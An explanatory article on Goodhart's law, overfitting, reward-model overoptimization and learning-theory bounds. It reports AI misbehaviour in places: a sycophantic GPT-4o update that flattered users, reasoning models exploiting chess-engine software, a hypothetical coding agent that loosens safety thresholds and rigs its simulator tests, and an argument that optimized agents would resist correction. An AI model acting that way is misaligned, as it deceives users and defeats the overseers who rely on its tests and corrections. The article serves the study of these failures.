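# Overfitting and Learning Theory as a Guide to Goodhart's Law

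## What overfitting and Goodhart's law have in common

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people or machines begin to optimize it. Overfitting occurs when a statistical or machine learning model fits its training data very closely but predicts new data less well than that fit would suggest. In both cases, someone optimizes a measure that usually tracks what they want until it no longer does. Overfitting has a mathematical theory of how large the gap between measure and goal can grow and how to limit it, while Goodhart's law had no formal statement for most of its history. Researchers disagree on whether the two are the same problem, but if they are, the theory of overfitting should explain a good deal about why targets fail in general.

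### The law and its four mechanisms

The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in a 1975 paper on British monetary management. He wrote that a pattern seen in statistics tends to break down when someone starts using it as a means of control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Keith Hoskin in 1996, and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Goodhart had in mind a regulator using a pattern in an economy, where other people can react. The later wording is broader and covers any measure that anyone pursues, including a score that a program computes from a fixed file of data. Both wordings imply that the measure stops tracking the thing measured, but not that the thing itself gets worse.

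The true objective is what the designer wants, and it is usually difficult or impossible to measure directly. The proxy is the measurable score that the designer optimizes instead. An option's proxy error is its proxy score minus its true value.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the link between a proxy and the true objective. *Regressional* Goodhart occurs because picking the options with the highest proxy scores also tends to pick large positive proxy errors, so the chosen options fall short of their scores. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization moves into a range where the relation between proxy and true objective differs from the observed one, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can register. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the true objective.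 *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In *adversarial* Goodhart, other agents manipulate the proxy for their own ends. For example, in a perhaps apocryphal story from colonial India, people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Choosing basketball players by height shows how regressional and extremal failures differ. Tall people play better on average, so a team chosen on height alone will probably be good, but not as good as its height would predict. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* roughly orders the mechanisms by when they appear as optimization gets stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal, and adversarial. If that order is right, a proxy that holds up under mild optimization has been tested only against the earliest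 failures.

### Fitting a model to a sample

Supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples, is a clean setting for the problem because both the true objective and the proxy have exact definitions. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the unknown source of the data, $\omega$ the parameters of a model, and $\mathcal{L}(x,\omega)$ the loss, a number that is larger the worse the model does on example $x$. The true objective is the expected score on data from that source,

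$$G(\omega) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[-\mathcal{L}(x,\omega)\right].$$

Nobody can compute this, since nobody has all the data. What the developer has is a finite sample $S$, the training set, and the average score on it:

$$M_S(\omega) = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\mathcal{L}(x,\omega).$$

Empirical risk minimization chooses the parameters with the best sample average. For a single model fixed in advance, that average is an unbiased estimate of the true objective. When the developer searches through many models for the highest average, the chosen model's average is a biased estimate, because part of it comes from accidents of the sample. The generalization gap is the difference between a model's score on the data used to choose it and its expected score on fresh data from the same source. Overfitting in its basic sense is a large generalization gap, but people also use the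 word more specifically for the stage of training when the training score still rises while the score on fresh data falls.

The standard defence is to split the data. Developers fit models on a training set, use a validation set to choose between them or decide when to stop training, and keep a test set for a final estimate. The validation and test sets are both holdouts, data that play no part in the fitting. A holdout works because its errors are independent of the training set's errors, so the accidents that favoured the winning model do not recur in it. The test score is therefore unbiased, at least until developers use it to choose models.

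### Optimizing a learned reward

Much of the recent work on Goodhart's law concerns language models and uses some specialized terms. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that maps situations to actions or prompts to responses, so a chatbot is a policy. A chatbot's developers would like to optimize qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, but OpenAI's introduction to the subject explains that people have to check things carefully to judge these. The developers therefore collect comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A second model, the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and produces a number, which becomes the proxy. Training adjusts the reward model until the preferred responses tend to get higher numbers than the rejected ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also lists programs that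 verify answers automatically and labels from other AI systems as sources of the proxy.

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n. The developer draws n responses from the reference policy (the policy before optimization) and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy itself. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup, which penalizes the policy for moving far from the reference policy.

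"Far" here has a definition. The KL divergence of a new policy $\pi$ from the reference policy $\pi_0$ is the average log-ratio of the probabilities they give to the new policy's responses,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on responses that the old one rarely gave. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 0.6 nats for n = 4 and 3.2 for n = 64. Reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000. On tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically continue reinforcement learning to roughly 10 nats before the true objective started to fall. Overoptimization is the stage beyond that point, where the proxy still rises while the true objective falls. Gao,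 Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in controlled experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Both overfitting and Goodhart's law apply to this procedure, because the reward model is fitted to a finite sample. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes preference optimization as introducing "a second layer of generalization". The reward model has to predict preferences about responses that people never compared, and optimization keeps changing which responses those are. If the longer answers in the comparisons were usually better, the reward model may reward length itself, and the policy will then produce answers longer than anyone wants.

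### A strong version of the law

In a 2022 essay, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that overfitting is an instance of a stronger law than Goodhart's. A researcher who wants an image classifier to be accurate on a test set can't train on that set, and can't train directly for accuracy because accuracy is not differentiable, so the researcher optimizes a proxy, which is a related loss on a related dataset. At first the proxy and the true objective improve together. Later the proxy keeps improving but the true objective levels off, and Goodhart's law describes only this much. With further training the true objective often gets worse, sometimes without limit, and can end up far worse than when training began. Sohl-Dickstein called this decline the strong version of Goodhart's law and argued that it is extremely general in machine learning and common outside it. The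 essay's examples include schools that train pupils for standardized tests at the expense of the underlying skills, and cash bonuses for each scientific publication.

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein distinguishes overfitting, where the proxy becomes better than the true objective, from the strong version of Goodhart's law, where the true objective gets worse. Selection on noisy scores, a popular explanation, doesn't account for the strong version. It explains why the winner turns out worse than its score suggested, but not why harder selection should produce worse winners.

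The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* argues that if the proxy is the true objective plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, maximizing the proxy is still the best course under a wide range of assumptions. Something else must make the true objective decline, and a trade-off can cause this. In an example from the comments on that post, a designer wants $x + y$ to be large, can reach only points with $x^2 + y^2 \le 2$, and measures only $x$. The best point is $x = y = 1$, with a total of 2. Pushing $x$ to its maximum of $\sqrt{2}$ forces $y$ to zero, and the total drops to about 1.41, even though the example involves no sampling or noise.

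Sohl-Dickstein's own account of the decline also involves a trade-off, which depends on a model class's capacity, or how many different patterns it can fit, including pure noise. The essay's example is a set of models fitted to the same ten data points. A model with 4 parameters cannot match the points exactly but passes smoothly near them. One with 10 parameters can match them only by swinging to extreme values elsewhere, while one with 10,000 matches them and stays smooth in between. The model with barely enough capacity does worst, which suggests either reducing capacity or increasing it far beyond that point. The essay applies both remedies, along with four others, to institutions.

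| Remedy | In machine learning | Proposed counterpart in institutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better-matched proxy | Training examples that resemble later use | Laws and incentives closer to the outcome people want |
| Regularization | A penalty on large parameters | Court fees that grow with the square of the number of lawsuits an organization files |
| Noise | Random jitter in inputs or parameters | Exams at unannounced times; random delays of about a second on securities trades |
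| Early stopping | An end to training when the validation score worsens | A short interval between a call for proposals and its deadline |
| Less capacity | A model too small to overfit | Campaign finance limits; a cap on the size of lobbying firms |
| More capacity | A model so large that fitting the data costs nothing elsewhere | An end to privacy, so that everyone can trust everyone |

Sohl-Dickstein presents the right-hand column as a set of ideas, calls the last one dystopian, and gives no data for any of them. Adding capacity works surprisingly well in machine learning, but he rejects it for institutions that already pursue the wrong goals. Later theory also suggests that optimizing a proxy further does not always do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is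 useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful, and prove that which one applies depends on how often very large proxy errors occur.

### Special case, same thing, or something narrower

Gao and colleagues regard overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is a score on finitely many samples and the true objective includes performance beyond them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's mathematical model of Goodhart's law also includes this case. They take any set of options, from research papers to the weights of a neural network, give each a true score $G$ and a measured score $M = G + \xi$, and study $G$ among the options with the highest $M$. Supervised learning is the case where $G$ is the population average and $M$ is the sample average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) similarly treats the error from a finite sample as a second source of misspecification,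 alongside writing down the wrong objective.

This view gives less support to the use of learning theory than it may seem to. A theorem about all proxies also covers sample averages, but the classical results on overfitting are about sample averages and need not hold for other proxies. The general framework also does not yet account for overfitting as it occurs in practice, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang concede, since very large networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict well.

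Some people drop the distinction altogether. "Overfitting is the same thing as goodhart's law," one commenter wrote under *Tests make creating AI hard*, a forum post about measures of progress in AI. A comment in the same thread describes the matching remedy, which is to train on a proxy, check the result on a test set, and change the training objective if the two disagree. Its writer would extend this to ethics, with a test set of unfamiliar moral problems. This works only if the test set measures the true objective. Image classifiers more or less have such a test set. For a reward model, held-out comparisons check its predictions about the old policy's responses, but the optimized policy produces different ones. Even fresh human ratings record what people approve of, which may differ from what they want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends adversarial prompts, safety tests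 and calibration checks as well as held-out human judgements.

The reply in that thread was that Goodhart's law is broader, because its standard examples include adversaries who try to break the proxy, and overfitting has no such adversaries. Much of causal Goodhart also has no counterpart in overfitting. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that building many windmills in one place changes the wind, whereas choosing a classifier does not change the photographs it will classify. Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of exams, where scores track knowledge until the incentive is strong enough to make students cheat. A student who memorizes last year's questions is doing roughly what an overfitted model does, but a student who cheats has found a way to raise the score that no larger sample of questions would expose. A participant in the discussion of *Constructing Goodhart* concluded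 that most remedies for overfitting do not carry over to Goodhart problems in, say, management, which conflicts directly with Sohl-Dickstein's programme.

The boundary is less clear than this argument suggests. Gao and colleagues cite work on "observational overfitting" in reinforcement learning and call it closely related to causal Goodhart. Adversarial behaviour may also arise without an outside opponent. According to *Embedded Agency*, a search through a large enough space is bound to find options that implement adversarial strategies. In 2022 Gao and colleagues judged their own models too weak to behave adversarially. Maier and colleagues cite a later experiment in which reasoning models, told to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the game's software once they inferred that they could not win legally.

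Overfitting is somewhat hard to place among the four mechanisms. It looks regressional because it involves selecting on the accidents of a sample. But the wild swings of the ten-parameter model look extremal, and Manheim and Garrabrant connect extremal Goodhart with *underfitting*, the use of a model too simple for the range into which optimization pushes it.

In practice, the positions differ on how much a larger sample would help. As the amount of data from the same source grows, the sample average converges to the population average, and the generalization gap closes for a fixed class of models of limited capacity. *Constructing Goodhart* retells an old story about Soviet nail factories that were judged on the number of nails they made and so produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. More data would not have helped there, because the problem would have been the same even if the managers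 had counted every nail without error.

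## The parts of the error when a proxy is optimized

The loss from optimizing a proxy can be split into four parts. Training may stop short of the best score, the sample is finite, the class of models may be too small, and the proxy may measure the wrong thing. Learning theory deals with the first three and usually assumes that the proxy is right. A larger sample usually helps an overfitted classifier because it reduces the second part of the loss, but counting every nail correctly would not have helped the Soviet factories, because the number of nails was the wrong thing to measure.

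### Deriving the four terms

The derivation is easier with losses, where lower is better. Let $T(f)$ be the true loss of a model $f$, which is its true value with the sign reversed. Let $P(f)$ be its average proxy loss over unlimited data, and $P_n(f)$ its average proxy loss on a sample of $n$ examples. The developer can compute only $P_n$. Five models come into it:

- $\tilde f$, the model that training returns
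- $f_n$, the model in the developer's class with the lowest $P_n$
- $f_{\mathcal F}$, the model in that class with the lowest $P$
- $f_P$, the model of any kind with the lowest $P$
- $f_T$, the model of any kind with the lowest $T$

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compared the returned model with the best possible one on unlimited data. Adding and subtracting the losses of the models in between gives

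$$P(\tilde f)-P(f_P)=\underbrace{P(\tilde f)-P(f_n)}_{\text{optimization}}+\underbrace{P(f_n)-P(f_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{P(f_{\mathcal F})-P(f_P)}_{\text{approximation}}.$$

A larger class lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, which more data then reduces.

All of this is still measured by the proxy. To get the true loss, add whatever remains when the proxy comparison is taken away from the true one:

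$$T(\tilde f)-T(f_T)=\text{optimization}+\text{estimation}+\text{approximation}+\underbrace{\left[T(\tilde f)-P(\tilde f)\right]-\left[T(f_T)-P(f_P)\right]}_{\text{misspecification}}.$$

The first bracket is the proxy error of the chosen model. The second is how much the best possible proxy score exceeds the best possible true value. An error that raises every model's score equally appears in both brackets and cancels. The misspecification term depends on which model training returns, so it can change during optimization. It can also be negative.

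Learning theory is most useful for understanding estimation error. For linear models with $d$ parameters trained on $n$ examples, Bottou and Bousquet bound the sum of the estimation and optimization errors by a constant times $\rho + \sqrt{d/n}$, where $\rho$ is how far above the lowest sample loss the optimizer may stop. Because the sample loss only approximates the expected loss on new data, making $\rho$ much smaller than the sampling error has little benefit. When computing time is scarcer than data, a less precise optimizer can produce a better model by processing more examples. In their analysis, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each randomly chosen example, is among the worst methods for minimizing the sample loss but among the best for learning a model that does well on new data.

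They fix the class of models and set aside the approximation error. Other theorists bound that error by assuming, for example, that the function to be learned is smooth. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), a survey, still bounds the total error by the sum of an approximation error, an optimization error and twice a statistical error. Both works define the best model as the one with the lowest expected loss. This amounts to setting $T = P$, so the misspecification term is zero by definition.

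If no model's proxy error is larger than $\delta$ in either direction, the misspecification term is at most $2\delta$. However, $\delta$ cannot be estimated from data scored by the proxy.

### More data and a worse choice

Suppose a designer has two options. Option A has a true value of 1.0. Option B has a true value of 0.8, but the proxy overrates it by a constant 0.3, so its long-run score is 1.1. The designer measures each option $n$ times, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, and picks the one with the higher average.

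The difference between the two averages has a mean of 0.1 in B's favour and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$. The chance of picking B is therefore $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{n/2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The search is exact and covers both options, so the optimization and approximation terms are zero. Picking A loses 0.1 on the proxy, and picking B loses 0.2 in true value.

| Measurements per option | Chance of picking B | Estimation error | Misspecification error | Expected true loss |
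| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 64% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 76% | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With 10,000 measurements, the designer would pick A less than once in a trillion attempts. The extra data have removed nearly all the estimation error, as learning theory predicts. But the designer only ever picked A because of noise, so removing the noise makes the wrong choice almost certain.

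With no proxy error, the same designer would pick A 76% of the time at $n = 25$ and almost always at $n = 10{,}000$. If the proxy overrated B by only 0.1, the designer would also almost always pick A in the long run, since A would still have the higher score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* defines reward misspecification as a failure to preserve the true order of preference. By that definition, a proxy that misjudges the value of every option is well specified if it ranks them correctly.

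### What a holdout can detect

Suppose the designer checks the winner on a holdout scored by the same proxy. At $n = 25$, the winner averages about 1.17 on the measurements used to choose it and would average about 1.06 on fresh ones. This drop of 0.11 is the generalization gap, and the designer can tell from it that the original score was partly luck. But the winner's true value averages only 0.87, and the designer can't detect the remaining 0.19 from the holdout.

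At $n = 10{,}000$ the winner scores 1.10 on both the original and the fresh measurements, but its true value is 0.80. The choice is as bad as it can be, even though the holdout shows no drop in score.

For any proxy and any model $f$ fixed in advance, the expected holdout loss is $P(f)$, whatever $T$ is. Two designers with the same proxy but opposite goals would therefore get identical holdout results. Detecting misspecification requires a different kind of measurement, one closer to the true objective.

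OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. In late April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Among other changes, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and looked at the same kind of ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These users seemed to like it. The offline evaluations also generally looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It began withdrawing the update within days.

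The trial users were new, so the trial could have exposed a model that had only learned the quirks of earlier raters. It was much less suited to exposing the difference between what users rate highly and what is good for them. OpenAI changed several things at once and thinks the combination may have caused the problem, so the case is not a clean experiment. Still, the people who noticed something were using a different measure from the one used in training.

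### Three gaps in a reward model

With a reward model, the error from a finite sample is harder to separate from the error from a wrong measure, because the proxy is itself trained. A commenter on the forum post announcing Gao and colleagues' experiments counted two levels of proxy: the mismatch between a learned objective and the real one, and the usual mismatch between training and test data. Leo Gao replied that there are three levels.

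| Gap | What goes wrong | Corresponding terms | What would reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-model | The reward model does not capture the human comparisons perfectly | Approximation and optimization | A larger reward model or better training |
| Train-test | The reward model and the resulting policy are less valid on unfamiliar data | Partly estimation, partly misspecification | Comparisons of the new policy's responses |
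| Intent-data | The comparisons reward what looks good to people, which may not be what they want | Misspecification | Better human judgements |

Gao's list matches the four terms only loosely. A reward model that fits its training comparisons but mispredicts new ones from the same source has an ordinary estimation error, and Gao's list has no separate category for this. The error belongs to the data-model gap if "data" means the source of the comparisons, and to the train-test gap if "data" means the sample.

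Collecting more comparisons of the old policy's responses does little to close the train-test gap, because the old policy only occasionally produces the kinds of response that the new one favours. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this problem by splitting a learned reward into a true part and a spurious feature that happened to accompany good responses in the preference data. As optimization becomes more aggressive, the spurious part can dominate the choice of responses. In the paper's two-point example, training on the reward lowers the true rate of acceptable responses, even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

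How an error is classified also depends on the stage of training. While developers fit the reward model, a shortage of comparisons causes estimation error. Once they freeze the reward model and train a policy against it, its score becomes the population proxy $P$, and every flaw in it becomes misspecification. More data can correct an error only if it is data for the stage at which the error arose, so more human comparisons might correct the reward model's flaws, but more prompts will not.

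Gao and colleagues' experiments use a gold reward model both to label the comparisons and to judge the results. This design removes the intent-data gap, which makes the other gaps measurable. In their announcement, they acknowledge that the omitted gap, the mismatch between labels and human intent, "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty" of specifying the right objective.

### Whether the split calls for a limit on optimization

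In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier and colleagues use a similar split to argue that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization. Approximation, estimation and optimization errors mean that a trained model almost never satisfies its stated objective, contrary to a common belief they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. The stated objective also fails to match the developer's intent, because human preferences are vague, vary with context and differ between people. Even one person's choices are often too inconsistent for a single utility function to describe. A bound on the proxy's excess loss therefore doesn't carry over to the true excess loss, which could be arbitrarily large.

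Maier and colleagues build on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result that the effect of strong optimization depends on how often very large proxy errors occur. They argue that nobody can check this frequency when the true objective can't be written down. Since a proxy leaves so much unconstrained, they consider it a plausible default that large errors will dominate and the true objective will eventually fall. They expect this to end in a loss of control, because capable agents would gain from resisting correction. Since nobody can tell in advance when the decline will start, they want developers to stop training early, with a safety margin, or to restrict the model's capacity.

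The conclusion does not follow from the split alone, which gives reasons to expect a nonzero loss but no reason to expect that the loss is large or grows with optimization. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which the true value and the proxy error are both normally distributed and the true value varies more. If the two are independent, with variances of 1 and 0.25, each further unit of proxy score adds about 0.8 units of true value, however high the score. More optimization therefore always helps in this example, even though the proxy error never disappears.

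The effect of a proxy's errors also depends on which responses they affect, not just on their size. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient methods, the standard kind of reinforcement learning for language models, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. They proved that some reward errors make the true reward rise faster. A policy can get stuck for an arbitrarily long time on mediocre responses that it already produces often, and a proxy that underrates those responses steers it away from them. Errors on responses that the initial policy almost never gives make practically no difference over a limited period of training. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly notes that knowing a proxy is "hackable", meaning that it ranks the worse of some pair of policies higher, isn't enough to tell whether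 the policy it produces will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic.

So the argument needs a further premise about how misspecification behaves under optimization. Maier and colleagues supply one, the claim about large errors, but they argue only that it is plausible and concede that the underlying theorems cover only specific families of distributions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more explicit set of premises. The agent knows its environment, maximizes a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes, and faces a vast number of outcomes whose true values are statistically independent. Under these conditions, avoiding catastrophe takes an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. In one of the paper's illustrations, an electricity provider rewards a coding agent for keeping outages low and passing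 simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass.

Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help to predict the value of similar ones. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping outcomes that share a value, and argue that the difficulty remains. They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, which applies when the agent's uninformed options are not all equally good. It states that however little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy that, with some limited amount of optimization, does better than an agent with no information. This supports limiting optimization rather than avoiding it altogether.

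A weaker version of Maier and colleagues' argument may hold without the extra premise. If the harm could be irreversible, not knowing the turning point is a reason for caution. How much caution depends on the probability of harm and the value of the optimization given up, and the split provides neither. Not knowing the turning point also makes their remedy hard to apply, because a developer needs some estimate of it to choose a safety margin.

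## How much a search can gain from noise alone

Estimation error is the only one of the four parts of the loss that learning theorists can bound before seeing the data. They do this by calculating how high a search could score if there were no pattern to find. If the labels in a data set come from coin flips, every rule for predicting new labels has a true accuracy of 50%, and any higher accuracy that a search finds is luck. Theorists call the set of rules under consideration a class. The greater a class's capacity (the range of patterns it can fit), the higher a search through it can score by luck.

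### The best of N rules

Suppose a developer tests $N$ rules on $n$ examples and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $D_i$ be the sample accuracy of rule $i$ minus its true accuracy. Each $D_i$ averages zero, but because the developer chooses by score, the chosen rule's sample accuracy could exceed its true accuracy by as much as the largest $D_i$.

Rakhlin (2024), in *Mathematical Statistics*, calls a mean-zero variable $X$ sub-Gaussian with variance factor $s^2$ if $\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda X} \le e^{s^2\lambda^2/2}$ for every $\lambda$. Roughly, its extreme values are no more common than those of a normal variable. An average of $n$ independent right-or-wrong scores meets this condition with $s^2 = 1/(4n)$. For any $\lambda > 0$, therefore,

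$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\max_i D_i} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda \max_i D_i} \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda D_i} \;\le\; N e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}.$$

The first inequality holds because the exponential function is convex, and the second because the largest of $N$ positive numbers is no larger than their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives a bound of $\ln N/\lambda + \lambda/(8n)$, which is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{8n\ln N}$:

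$$\mathbb{E}\max_i D_i \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2n}}.$$

The bound holds whatever the rules' true accuracies are and however similar the rules are to each other. Squaring the number of rules, $N$, raises it by only about 41%. The table compares the bound with the best score, on average, among classifiers that guess every label by a coin flip.

| Rules tried | Best score on 100 examples | Bound | Best score on 10,000 examples | Bound |
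| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 58% | 61% | 50.8% | 51.1% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 69% | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 74% | 76% | 52.4% | 52.6% |

So if a developer tries a million rules, a best score of 74% on 100 examples is no evidence of a real pattern, but a best score of 55% on 10,000 examples would be strong evidence of one. The winning rule's true accuracy is 50% in every cell, however many rules the developer tries.

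*From Approximation to Emergence* gives a version of the bound that holds for every rule at once, a property called uniform convergence. With a million rules and 10,000 examples, there is at least a 95% chance that no rule's sample accuracy is more than 3 percentage points from its true accuracy. The book interprets $\ln N$ as the length of the description needed to specify the chosen rule. Picking out one rule in a million takes about 20 bits, and a rule that takes far fewer bits to describe than there are examples is unlikely to match random labels. These results assume that the developer fixes the list of rules before seeing any scores. Someone who uses earlier scores to build new rules can gain much more from noise.

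### Classes with infinitely many rules

Infinitely many straight lines can divide a plane, so $\ln N$ is infinite for a class of lines and therefore useless. But many lines label a given set of points the same way, and only the distinct labelings matter. A class *shatters* a set of points if it can produce every possible labeling of them. Its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Lines can shatter some sets of three points but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

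The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits a class of VC dimension $k$ to at most $\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}$ labelings of $n$ points. For lines and 100 points, the limit is 166,751 of about $10^{30}$ possible labelings. With that limit, the finite-class bound implies that the best line would score at most 74.5% on average if the labels were coin flips.

The VC dimension often grows with the number of parameters, but the two can differ greatly. The rules that take the sign of $\sin(ax)$ have one parameter, $a$, but an infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can match any labels on any number of suitably chosen points. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, stress that capacity is a property of the class, not of its members. A short list of rules has low capacity even if each rule is very complicated.

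The VC dimension depends on the worst possible set of points. Rademacher complexity depends on the points a developer actually has. For rules $h$ that output $+1$ or $-1$, and independent coin flips $\sigma_i$ with the same two values, it is

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i)\right].$$

Each product $\sigma_i h(x_i)$ is $+1$ if the rule matches the random label and $-1$ if it doesn't, so the average is twice the rule's accuracy minus one. The expected best accuracy on random labels is therefore $(1+\hat{\mathfrak R}_n)/2$. The complexity is 0 for a single fixed rule and 1 for a class that can produce every labeling. For the million coin-flip classifiers, it is about 0.05 on 10,000 examples and about 0.48 on 100.

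Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, derived error bounds from Rademacher complexity for decision trees, neural networks and other models. On average over samples, the winner's sample accuracy on real labels exceeds its true accuracy by at most the Rademacher complexity, which is twice what the class could gain over chance on random labels.

### Counting selection in bits

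A search can also be described by how improbable its result would have been without it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), where he takes the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of all outcomes that are at least as preferred as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates the definition with a default distribution, which describes what would happen without the optimizer. If $p$ is the default probability of doing at least as well, the optimization power is $-\log_2 p$ bits. Reaching the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes takes 2 bits, because $p = 2/8$.

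For best-of-n, the natural default is a single draw from the reference policy. The best of $n$ draws typically lies in about the top $1/n$ of responses, so selection amounts to roughly $\log_2 n$ bits, or 6 bits for $n = 64$ and 20 for a million. For a class of $N$ candidates scored on $n$ examples, setting $b = \log_2 N$ turns the finite-class bound into about $\sqrt{0.35\,b/n}$, so the amount a search can gain from noise depends on the bits of selection per example.

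Capacity and optimization power are the same in this formula because the developer tests every rule in the class. If the developer tests only 1,000 of the million rules, the capacity of the class doesn't change, but the optimization power falls from 20 bits to 10. On 10,000 examples, the average best score then falls from 52.4% to 51.6%. Capacity limits how much any search through the class can gain, but the actual gain depends on the selection made, and some bounds use that selection directly.

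Yudkowsky's measure can also be large when capacity is small. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one of which brings about the best possible world and the other a taco. Choosing between two buttons involves almost no capacity, yet the measure assigns the first button an enormous number of bits if the default covers all possible worlds. The commenter considers finding the right default to be basically the whole problem. For language models, the reference policy provides that default, but the measure still uses only the order of outcomes. Twenty bits of optimisation on a proxy therefore show how far up the proxy's ranking a search has climbed, but not how well the result does on the true objective.

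### Networks that can fit random labels

Neural networks pose a serious difficulty for explanations based on capacity. Van Erven (2024) states in *Machine Learning Theory 2024* that the VC dimension of a standard type of network is roughly its number of parameters. The theory then implies that learning needs many more examples than parameters, but practitioners often succeed with far fewer.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested the capacity of image classifiers by training them on random labels. One network with about 1.6 million parameters learned from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Without explicit regularization, it reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels and 86% accuracy on test images. On random labels it also reached 100% in training, but only 10% on test images, which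 is chance. A larger network fit 95% of about a million random labels in 1,000 categories. Training on random labels took only a little longer than on true labels, and the networks could also fit images of pure noise.

These results put the Rademacher complexity close to 1, where the bound is useless because it only rules out overstating accuracy by more than about 100 points, which is impossible anyway. The generalization gap was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. The architecture, training procedure and images were the same in both cases, so no measure based on those alone can explain the difference.

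The theorems are still correct. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, low capacity is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, but a model can do well on a particular source without one. The random-label results rule out the simplest explanation based on effective capacity, which counts only the models that training can reach, because the same training procedure reached models that fit pure noise. Training on *real* labels may still reach only a small, well-behaved set.

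*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) showed that even this can fail. It constructed a problem in which each input has a few coordinates that determine the label and very many that contain only noise. Training a linear classifier adds the examples together, so the classifier's weights retain the noise from each training example. On a new example, the noise terms nearly cancel and the signal contributes about 4 points towards the correct label, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training example, the noise also matches the copy of it in the weights, which contributes about 32 more points.

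If we reverse the noise in every training example, the signal still contributes 4 points towards the correct label, but the noise contributes about 32 against it, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed noise is exactly as probable as the original, so this sample is just as typical. A uniform bound has to cover the classifier on nearly all typical samples, and Nagarajan and Kolter proved that the bound therefore can't be much below 100%. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all with test errors near zero.

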